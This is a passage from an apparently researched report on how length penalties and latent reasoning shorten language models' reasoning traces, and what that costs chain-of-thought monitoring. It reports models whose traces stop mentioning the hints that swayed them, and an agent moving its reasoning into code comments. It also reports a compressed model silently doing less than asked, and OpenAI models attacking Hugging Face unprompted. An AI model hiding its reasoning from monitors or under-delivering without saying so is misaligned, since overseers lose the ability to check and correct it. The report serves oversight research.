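| Plain length penalty | 0 | 64.8% | 10.5% |
| Quality threshold, fixed budget | 42 | 74.0% | 3.0% |
| Budget set for each input | 24 | 75.2% | 2.7% |
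| Penalty strength adjusted during training | 20 | 75.7% | 2.6% |
| Full reward | 14 | 78.6% | 1.6% |

The full reward uses the formula above and limits the penalty when it would otherwise rank a clearly worse answer above a better one. Compared with training for quality alone, this reward cut the median trace from 62 tokens to 14 and raised quality from 73.2% to 78.6%. Setting a separate budget for each input produced the largest single cut in length after the threshold.

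These figures all describe the teacher, a model that writes a rationale followed by a query. With the full reward, 98.5% of its outputs still contain written reasoning, though 14 tokens is only about a dozen words. The phone runs the student, a smaller model distilled from the teacher. The student keeps its intermediate steps in internal vectors, using more steps for harder inputs, and outputs only the query. If an input is too ambiguous, the phone passes it to a stronger model elsewhere.

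### A small task with little to monitor

Alibaba moved reasoning out of text in its phone model to save computation. This is weak evidence that poorer developers will do so first, because Alibaba is a large company with leading models. The constraint was the phone's limited computing power, which affects any firm that wants to run a model on a phone, however many chips it owns.

Few people would rely on a monitor for this task, since a mistake usually just produces an irrelevant shopping suggestion. The phone-based predictions also supplied only about 0.1% of Taobao's candidate products and 0.3% of the products users saw, across Android and iPhone combined.

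The model's input can include guesses about whether the user is married or has children, and one sample history includes a purchase of pregnancy tests. A written rationale might still show whether a suggestion relied on such details. With the student model, an auditor would have to infer this from the suggestions alone.

Alibaba's engineers can still read the teacher's rationales, but those explain the teacher's queries. The student may reach the same query in a different way, and the engineers report no test of this. They also don't report the student's accuracy separately, so we can't tell how much quality it lost without written rationales.

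The teacher's improvement also calls for caution, because the engineers used the same kind of automated judgment to reward the model during training and to grade it afterwards. Some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. The engineers describe checks by human reviewers but don't give the results. The average response time fell from 3.00 seconds to 0.76 on a specialised chip, and from 4.13 to 2.70 on a desktop processor. Those reductions reflect both shorter traces and a smaller model, and neither test used a phone.

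Other deployers could add latent reasoning to an open-weight model without designing a new model. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) attached a small module to an existing language model. They took the model's own reasoning traces, replaced some sentences with vectors from the module, and trained the module until its vectors helped the model predict the remaining sentences. Further training let the model choose when to switch from text to vectors.

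They tested the method on finding plot holes in stories and planning the next chapter of a book. Reasoning became 77–92% shorter, and the model kept 69–96% of the improvement it would have gained from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each vector costs about 8% more to produce than a text token, but the model needs far fewer steps. The trace still marks where the model switches to vectors and how many it plans to use, so an overseer can see roughly how much reasoning is missing but can't read it. This is a research result, and the tasks, like Alibaba's, are far from dangerous.

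### Agents that use tools

Written reasoning matters more when a model can run commands or change files. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, offers the nearest comparison to Alibaba's case, though its agent still reasons in text. Cursor retrained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 on code and then on software tasks to make an agent called Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor used a length penalty to make the agent quick on easy requests while letting it think for longer on hard ones:

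penalty = ((1 + k × x)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the agent's reasoning tokens, the text of its tool calls and their results, its final message, and the number of tool calls and turns. The settings k and q control how quickly the penalty's growth slows as x rises. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, and so does raising it from 99 to 120. The same amount of extra work therefore adds much more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one.

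Cursor reports that the penalty led the agent to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls at once, but doesn't say how much shorter the reasoning became. The finished agent used about as many tokens as other leading models, so Cursor's report isn't evidence of drastic compression.

Cursor also noticed that during training the agent began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, which it gives as an example of the unexpected behaviour it sometimes corrects with additional rewards. The length penalty may not be the cause, because it counts the text of tool calls as well as reasoning tokens. A monitor that read only the reasoning trace would miss any reasoning the agent had moved into code comments.

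*FrogNano* (2026) describes a gentler penalty, used to train a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. Training penalised the agent only for tokens beyond a free allowance, and only when it completed the task. This might suit an overseer better than Nvidia's hard cap, which shortened failed attempts most.

Deployers can also run tool-using agents with no reasoning trace. When reasoning is on in DeepSeek-V4, the standard tool instructions require the model to finish reasoning before it calls a tool, so a monitor could in principle read the plan and block the action. With reasoning off, the model calls the tool without writing out any reasoning first.

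*DeepSeek-V4* recommends non-thinking models for certain agent software, such as Terminus, that returns tool results as if they were user messages. V4 normally keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a task with tools, but in ordinary chat it discards that reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, so this software may lose the benefit of the saved reasoning. DeepSeek's advice seems to be more about compatibility than price, but a deployer that follows it gets an agent that produces no reasoning trace.

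Developers can also save tokens by keeping reasoning traces. DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded its traces at each new user message, even during tool use, and then had to work out again where it was in the task. DeepSeek considered this a waste of tokens, so its successor, V4, keeps the full history.

It is unclear how often deployers turn reasoning down or off. The settings and experiments show what deployers can do, but usage figures would have to come from the companies that run the models. A host can count how many requests use each effort level, but a deployer running downloaded weights on its own chips may be the only one who knows how it uses them. It is also unclear whether anyone has deployed a tool-using agent that reasons in vectors, which would be much more worrying than a model that recommends products.

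## Whether shorter reasoning is harder to oversee

A shorter reasoning trace matters for oversight only if the missing text contained information an overseer could have used. Compression could remove such information because a length penalty rewards correct answers and few tokens, but not an honest account of where an answer came from, so the sentence a monitor needs may be among the first to go. Alternatively, compression may remove only repetition, such as repeated checks of a sum that was already correct.

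Several groups have shortened models' reasoning traces and checked what a reader could still learn from them. The results depend a good deal on what the reader wants to know.

### Predicting what a model will do

The broadest of these tests is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, from October 2026. Lewis-Lim and colleagues retrained three open-weight models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on 2,223 competition maths problems. They used three of the rewards that open-weight developers have tried: a hard cap, a length requested in the prompt, and Kimi k1.5's relative penalty. They ran the models trained on requested lengths at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings per model and 15 in all.

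They measured faithfulness by having a second model, the predictor, guess the first one's answer to a similar question, once without the trace and once with it. The predictor sees the original question and answer either way. Most of the questions ask for a judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will quit. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

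gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the trace and 75% with it, the trace adds 15 of the 40 missing percentage points, so the gain is 37.5%. A rise from 80% to 87.5% is the same gain, because it adds 7.5 of the 20 missing points.

The table shows the gain for each model, averaged over seven sets of questions and three predictors.

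| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Hard cap | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Relative penalty | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Requested length, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Requested length, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Requested length, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. That looks like good evidence that shorter reasoning is harder to oversee, though the losses don't follow trace length very closely. The relative penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, to around 350 tokens, and the model's gain rose. Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as much when asked for 3,000 tokens, and its gain fell by 18 points.

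### Answers that stopped following the reasoning

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the models answering less consistently. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 60% of the time, and no trace can improve on that. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question to find this ceiling. In the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, the models had become less consistent by 1 to 9 percentage points, and the lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of them. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

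On the diabetes questions, for example, Olmo3-7B before the training answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After the training, with 1,000 tokens requested, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for the diabetic range, about half for the prediabetic range and a quarter for normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The gain from reading the traces fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

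An auditor who relied on those traces would be misled, whatever the reason. The reason matters to a developer, who can easily find this kind of damage without a monitor by asking the model the same question ten times. The comparison is with the original models, so some of the inconsistency could come from the extra maths training rather than from the pressure on length.

Training on requested lengths also improved consistency on some questions. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign, its consistency rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness score rose by around 20 points.

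A smaller part of the loss does come from the text. It is concentrated in cases where the second question gets a different answer from the first, the cases an overseer would most like to predict. In these cases, the original models' traces already lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. For example, Olmo3-7B answered no for a patient with low genetic risk and yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. In its trace for the first patient, the model had played down genetic risk and based its answer on glucose, so all three predictors guessed no for the second. After the training, the traces lowered the predictors' accuracy on such cases by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings.

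### Detecting an outside influence

Many monitors look for a particular influence on the answer, a narrower task than predicting behaviour. The auditor does this when she checks for loyalty points. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the monitor and planted two kinds of influence in the models' input.

The monitor's score, g-mean squared, is the share of influenced answers it flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

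The complication is that the model would sometimes have given the same answer anyway, and nobody can tell which answers those are. Suppose a model picks option A in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 50% with one. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 A answers, or 60%. A monitor that flags 60% of them gets full marks for detection, and one that flags 45% gets 0.75. If it also stays silent on 90% of the answers it should leave alone, its score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. (The measure checks only how many A answers the monitor flags, so a monitor that flagged the wrong ones could still do well.)

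One of the planted influences was the user's opinion. For example, a model might be asked whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy after reading messages that reveal the user's politics. Models often shift their answers to please the user, which is known as sycophancy. The monitor could still detect sycophancy after compression. No retrained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces tended to open with a summary of who the user was and what they believed, and then connected the answer to it. A model can state this kind of influence in one sentence, so it fits in a short trace.

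The other influence was a misleading sentence in a medical exam question, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues believe the answer is A. Most of the retrained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at the tightest setting, which requested 512 tokens, the scores of all three models fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

After the training, some traces no longer mentioned the misleading sentence that had influenced the answer. In one case the correct drug was dantrolene, but the question included a claim that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine both before and after the training. The original model gave the claim as its reason, while the retrained one made a clinical argument for the drug. Among answers that went along with the misleading sentence, the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in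 40% of the retrained Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 6% of the original's.

Other traces kept the sentence but used it differently. Qwen3-4B gave medical grounds for an answer and then added that colleagues had correctly identified it, as though their opinion only confirmed a conclusion reached independently. The share of such answers rose from 11% to 37%.

The size of the loss depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's (correlation 0.68), and less on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B at 512 requested tokens wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a hard cap, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. If this holds more widely, it matters most for developers whose models are wordy, because cutting a wordy model's reasoning to the length of a terse model's might leave it harder to monitor than the terse model.

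The tightest setting also cut accuracy on a standard set of maths problems from around 90% to under 70% on all three models, a drop any developer would notice. The relative penalty shortened the traces on these problems by 71–84%, kept accuracy within about two points of its starting level, and did much less harm to monitoring. A developer that refuses to give up accuracy would therefore avoid the worst of that harm. Accuracy isn't a complete safeguard, though, because the relative penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score by nearly ten points without hurting its maths.

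Compression can also change how often misleading prompts influence a model's answers. The retrained models were no more sycophantic than the originals, but some were more easily swayed by the misleading medical sentences. With the relative penalty, a false claim about what doctors usually diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong answer by 39 percentage points, up from 25. The monitoring score doesn't include this change. A monitor that caught the same share of influenced answers as before would miss more of them in total.

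### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Two earlier experiments, which used partly the same models, reached opposite conclusions about faithfulness. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) retrained two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using a penalty that shortens only correct answers. In a follow-up posted on an online forum in 2026, two researchers reported that Arora and Zanette had found that faithfulness fell as the penalty got stronger. The two researchers scored the same retrained models again and found that it rose.

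Both teams used a common test in which the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint attached, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Only answers that switch to the hinted option count. The teams disagree on what a faithful trace has to contain. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a trace passed if it mentioned the hint. The other two researchers had another language model judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentioned the professor, included a promise to think independently and then gave the professor's answer would pass Arora and Zanette's check but fail the other one.

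The two measures can move in opposite directions. As an invented example, suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option both before and after compression.

| What the trace does with the hint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions it but claims to set it aside | 50 | 15 |
| Never mentions it | 20 | 40 |

The share of traces that mention the hint falls from 80% to 60%, which means the model leaves it out twice as often. But the share in which the model reports depending on the hint rises from 30% to 45%, so what it does write is more honest.

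The stricter definition is the better test of faithfulness, since a trace that claims to set the hint aside gives a false account of the answer. The looser one has some value for a monitor, because a mention of the hint is a clue even when the text around it is untrue, just as the loyalty number at the bottom of the hotel note gave the employee away. A developer that reported only the 45% would describe faithfulness accurately but omit what an overseer had lost.

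The two researchers also retrained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model themselves, and faithfulness on the stricter definition rose steadily as the traces got shorter. One possible explanation is that short traces were always more faithful and the penalty just made the model write more of them. To test this, they worked out how faithful the original model would have been if it had written traces of the new lengths. For the most heavily penalised model in that comparison, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained, and they didn't find a convincing reason for it.

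The researchers then showed each model its own trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked the reverse question, because models tend to be biased towards either yes or no. The models trained to be brief were more likely to report using the hint, even when reading a trace that the original model had written. This suggests that the training changed more than the length of the text. However, moving the hint from the middle of the prompt to the beginning or the end changed the faithfulness rates considerably.

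The choice of definition affects the medical results too. Lewis-Lim et al. told their monitor not to count a trace that used the colleagues' opinion only to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds. Many of the influences counted as hidden for Qwen3-4B were therefore still mentioned in its traces. A monitor told to flag any mention would catch them but would also raise more false alarms. Changing the instructions would not help with the traces in which Qwen3-8B left out any mention of the opinion.

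But definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, since both groups used strict ones and got different results. The amount of compression may explain some of the rest. The two researchers cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning to about 15% of its original length and couldn't cut it further without ruining the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found their large losses when the requested length was 512 tokens, which cut their version of Qwen3-4B's reasoning on maths problems to only 8% of its original length. The relative penalty cut it to 16%, and losses at that level of compression were mostly small. So faithfulness might rise at first as traces get shorter and then fall, although neither group tested one method over the whole range.

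These experiments are only part of the literature, and other work reports losses of monitorability, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changing the text and leaving the model alone

Retraining changes the model as well as its traces, so it is hard to tell how much the missing text would have helped a monitor. *OwlSight* (2026), which introduces a monitor of the same name, avoids this problem by editing traces after the model has written them, removing redundant reasoning but keeping the answer and the key logical steps. On a scale from 0 to 100, the monitor's average g-mean squared over 11 kinds of behaviour fell from 69.6 to 65.5 with fine categories, and from 66.8 to 60.8 with coarse ones.

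The model's behaviour was identical in both versions, so the whole loss comes from the difference in the text. Some apparent repetition evidently helps a monitor slightly. The monitor also used the same thresholds as for full-length traces, and adjusting them might recover some of the loss.

But longer traces can be worse for oversight than shorter ones. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems with three limits on response length. They used a simpler version of g-mean squared, the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other answers that it does not flag.

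| Limit on response length | Maths | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

A longer reasoning limit made the model slightly more capable and generally harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra length encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning in which a monitor has trouble finding what matters. The shortest limit in the study is about the same as the hard caps that other researchers have used to save tokens, so a developer might cut its costs and make its model's reasoning easier to monitor at the same time. The study covers one small model trained on one kind of data, and the differences on science and general questions are slight.

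The choice of training data seems to matter more than the length limit. When Xiong and colleagues took a model trained on maths, code and science and trained it further to follow detailed instructions, its peak score rose from 0.42 to 0.57. This increase is twice the difference in scores between the shortest and longest limits.

They also warn that a high g-mean squared could give a "false sense of monitorability". Judging by the models' attention, the final answers of their more monitorable models drew more on the prompt and less on the reasoning trace. Such a model might mention a hint because it follows the prompt closely, even though its reasoning has little to do with its answer. To check, they altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and looked at whether the answer changed to match. The versions of Qwen3-4B that scored well on monitorability generally did well on this test too.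 For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one in the table, the two results were less reliably linked outside maths.

### More misbehaviour to catch

An overseer also has to care about what the model does. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals on harmful requests, harmful agent tasks, questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and exam questions in 29 languages. The tests measure behaviour, and no monitor reads the traces. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Higher figures are better in every column except agent tasks, where lower is better.

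| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| Requested length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Maximum length | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Deleting less useful tokens | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
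| Training on short, preferred answers | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

Training a model with Aggarwal and Welleck's length rewards lowered its safety on harmful requests by about ten points, but made it better at languages and at recognising questions it couldn't answer. A developer that tested only those two abilities would think compression had improved its model.

Length doesn't explain these differences. On the harmful requests, the model trained on requested lengths wrote 19% less than the original and lost ten points, while the method that deletes tokens shortened the output by 27% and lost only 3.5. When told to be concise, the model wrote 29% more on these requests and still became less safe.

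The effects also vary by model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the requested-length reward hardly affected safety, but recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, another method of shortening traces lowered safety by ten points and raised multilingual accuracy by nearly eight points.

Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the loss of safety. Retraining may overwrite some of the parameters that earlier safety training had adjusted, or the model may have been using part of its trace to consider whether a request was harmful. The second would be worse for oversight, because a monitor could also have used that part of the trace. The researchers didn't test either explanation. An automated judge decided which responses were safe, and it agreed with human labels in 90% of the 513 cases they checked. The ten-point losses are probably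 real, but some of the two- or three-point differences may not be.

The two forum researchers found a subtler change in a compressed Qwen3-4B. They gave it code and asked it to turn one part of a class into a separate function, then return the whole program. The model made the edit correctly, but in two of the tasks it often stopped before copying out the rest of the class. It was capable of finishing, since its performance recovered when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed an edit.

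Another language model then read the traces but couldn't detect the omission, because the compressed model hadn't written anything about leaving code out. The shortcut was fairly harmless in this case, but it is an example of a length penalty teaching a model to do less than the user asked without giving a monitor any sign of it. A test that plants hints in the prompt would not find this behavior.

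### Compressing with oversight in mind

The last row of the table on Qwen3-8B comes from an attempt to avoid these losses. Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same request in which the better answer was also the shorter one. They then used direct preference optimization, a standard method, to train the model to prefer that answer. The model therefore learned brevity from examples that were also good in other respects, on both ordinary and technical requests.

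The model's traces became 19.3% shorter on two sets of maths problems, with no loss of accuracy. Safety on harmful requests fell by 3.8 points instead of ten, and the other measures changed by less than a point. On a different 8-billion-parameter model, the same training raised safety from 71.5% to 82.2%.

The saving is much smaller than a length penalty can achieve, and it disappeared on harder problems. On two years of AIME questions, the traces became 4.5% and 6.7% longer and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. A developer that needs to halve its costs would get little from this method. Zeng and colleagues present their result as evidence that compression doesn't have to make a model less safe, but they can't tell whether the choice of examples or the training method produced it.

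In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested their method of restoring monitorability on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than the other models in these experiments. They first compressed its traces with a length penalty and had a language model rate them from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions. It fell less on AIME problems, from 3.87 to 3.63, and hardly at all on a broad set of exam questions. The compressed traces still scored close to full marks, which fits the view that most of the missing text was repetition.

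To repair the traces, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that is informative about its own answer. The model writes several traces and answers for the same question, and the training program calculates how probable each answer is given each trace:

reward = (log of the answer's probability given its own trace − log of its average probability given all the traces) ÷ number of tokens in the answer

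Suppose an answer is one token long and has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 given the other three traces. The average of the four probabilities is 0.4, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.69. If the trace were so vague that the answer was no more likely after it than after the others, the reward would be zero.

The program concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model gets no extra reward for improving traces that are already informative. A model might also raise its reward by inventing a private code, in which an odd phrase in the trace always leads to a certain answer. To discourage this, the program penalises the model when a given trace starts leading to different answers than it did before.

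On the science questions, the repair recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. When Anwar and colleagues counted only the worst of four attempts at each question, it recovered 60.8% of the loss. But the training had used questions of the same kind. On AIME problems, the repair recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept less of the saving. The score is also limited as a measure of oversight, because a language model rates only how complete and readable a trace is, and a trace could get full marks without revealing a planted hint.

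### Larger models and longer tasks

The evidence is thinnest for capable models that act over many steps, which are the models overseers worry about most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent works through a long task while pursuing a second, hidden one, and a monitor tries to detect the hidden task. But the models they could afford to train couldn't do the tasks, and in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters failed too often for the results to be meaningful. Zeng and colleagues did test agents, but they measured whether the agents completed harmful tasks, not whether a monitor could have anticipated this.

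An agent may make hundreds of small decisions, and a length penalty could remove the explanation for any of them. In a medical question, by contrast, a single sentence is enough to connect one influence to one answer. But a long task also requires more working memory, which should keep more of the reasoning in the text. Experiments on exam questions can't show which effect is larger.

The retraining in these experiments was also light. Lewis-Lim and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained a small set of new ones, and Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps. A developer that applies a length penalty throughout a full training run would put much more pressure on the traces. The results for gpt-oss-120b give some idea of the possible effect. Its score on the science questions fell by 0.18 in the first 100 steps of compression and by another 0.14 in the next 100, so the decline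 had slowed only a little when training stopped.

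## Whether restraint by leading firms protects the rest of the field

Suppose the leading firms decided that losses like these weren't worth the savings and kept their models' reasoning traces long and readable. This would protect the rest of the field if it changed what other developers and deployers do. Even if it didn't, it might be enough, provided that nearly all the models capable of serious harm belong to the leading firms.

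### How compression spreads

Published research is the best-documented way that methods for shortening reasoning spread, and most of it doesn't come from the leading firms. Naver took its length rewards from a paper by two academics about three months after the paper came out. Moonshot and Nvidia have described their own methods. All of these methods remain available to other developers even if a leading firm refuses to use a length penalty.

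One idea has travelled from published research to a leading firm. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer. A looped model sends the output of a block of its layers back into the same block several times before it writes the next token:

layers in a row = layers outside the block + (layers in the block × passes)

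Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them six times. It then works through 80 + 120 = 200 layers for each token, twice as many as without the loop. The extra passes produce no text for a monitor to read.

Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50–90% less computing power. If these savings hold up in large models, they would be especially useful to a developer short of chips.

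Smaller developers could have learned about the technique without OpenAI. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI drew at least partly on a published paper. Korbak and colleagues had cited that paper in 2025 when listing designs that might weaken monitoring. OpenAI's use of the technique suggests that it is worth using in a leading model. According to Kahn, several safety experts were more worried about this precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

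That is still conjecture. Astra is only a month old, and no developer seems to have announced that it is following OpenAI's example. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki's reply that the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Rivals can respond to OpenAI's restraint only if they believe in it, and they can't inspect Astra to see how much it loops.

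Distillation is another possible channel, because a model trained on another's traces tends to pick up their length and style. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs became long-winded in this way, with one averaging over 10,000 tokens on maths problems. Training on shorter traces should likewise produce models that write shorter ones.

It is hard to show that terse reasoning has passed from a leading firm to a poorer one. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models and copying their reasoning steps. These are only accusations, and most leading firms now hide their raw reasoning traces. A developer could still train on the summaries that customers see, and its model might then learn to write short, tidy traces that leave out much of its reasoning, but this is conjecture.

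Hiding the traces also prevents other developers from following the example of a leading firm that keeps its model's reasoning long and clear. Kahn notes that doing part of the reasoning inside the model instead of in text makes distillation even harder, which gives a leading firm a commercial reason, besides saving tokens, to move away from text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the main exception, since anyone can read their reasoning traces and train on them. There seems to be no public account of a commercial developer training on these traces to make its own model briefer. Doing so might be fairly harmless, because the traces are clipped but readers can still follow them. It would probably damage legibility less than experimenting with a harsh length penalty.

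Price competition links the leading firms to the rest of the field, but in the documented cases the leading firms were the ones responding, with OpenAI and Anthropic changing their prices in response to Chinese models. Leading firms plausibly put pressure on Chinese developers too. In September, Astra at low effort cost less than half as much per task as Kimi K3, and Moonshot could narrow the gap by making K3 write less. DeepSeek promised lower token use a few weeks later, though it didn't present this as a reply to OpenAI. If the leading firms kept their reasoning traces long and charged for them, they would relieve some of this pressure. But a poorer developer would still save money by compressing its traces, and it would win more customers if its rivals didn't compress theirs.

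### Why the leading firms' traces may matter most

Even if restraint by leading firms doesn't spread to smaller developers, it could still cover the most dangerous models. Korbak and colleagues argue that the more severe risks typically require advanced capabilities. To carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, or copy its own parameters out of a company unnoticed, a model probably has to plan over many steps, so much of the planning should appear in its reasoning trace. A handful of firms will probably have the first models able to do these things, so the first written evidence would probably appear in those firms' traces.

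In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation, also said it relied heavily on the traces. Alibaba's shopping model has a much smaller job and seems unlikely to leave investigators with a comparable problem.

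Leading firms are also better placed to use a readable trace, because they run their models on their own servers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all of Astra's work with tools, including work for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". DeepSeek could monitor requests to its own service in the same way, but it can't monitor copies of its models that other people run.

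Legible traces also do nothing to stop a criminal who downloads a model, because he won't run a monitor that would flag his own misuse. An open-weight developer that keeps its traces readable mainly helps honest deployers, who want to know when the model goes wrong, and researchers.

### How long the leading firms stay ahead

The weakness in this argument is that other developers catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how quickly. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose benchmarks for each. They scored each model as a percentage of the era's best result on each benchmark, averaged the percentages, and timed how long an open-weight model took to match an early leading model of that era.

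| Leading model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, which is a generous reading. The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to a halving, but the fall to 6 is only 29%, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Their own preferences also suggest that benchmarks overstate how good the open-weight models are. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

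Leading firms also have their models for some time before releasing them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a more recent delay of 114 days, between Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If that delay were typical, a leading firm would have roughly eight and a half months between finishing a model and an open-weight model matching it. For the first few of those months, the firm might be the only one monitoring the model's reasoning traces.

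On 3 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If open-weight models took 4.8 to 6 months to match it, anyone could download a model with similar abilities between late January and early March 2027. After that, OpenAI's restraint would limit only the use of copies that OpenAI runs. The benchmarks behind the 4.8-to-6-month estimate cover programming, research and office tasks, so cyber skills might take more or less time to match.

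Open-weight models already do too much work to ignore. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that serves such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March. The comparison is loose because the Fireworks figure is from August, nearly five months later, and the OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT. Fireworks is also only one host, so its traffic doesn't show what share of all AI use runs on open weights.

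Volume matters because even rare failures add up. A rough way to compare two groups of models is:

uncaught harm = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share missed × harm per case

Suppose the leading firms' models and the open-weight models each perform 100 million tasks a day and misbehave once in every 10 million. Each group then produces ten cases of misbehavior a day. If the leading firms' monitors catch nine of theirs and nobody monitors the open-weight models, one case gets through in the first group and ten in the second. The leading firms' models would still be the bigger problem only if each of their uncaught failures did more than ten times as much harm. That seems quite possible for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but it becomes less so as the open-weight models catch up.

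### What the leading firms have promised

The closest thing to a joint position is a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them in training and deployment decisions. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

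The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. No author or expert who endorsed the paper listed a Chinese developer or Mistral as an affiliation.

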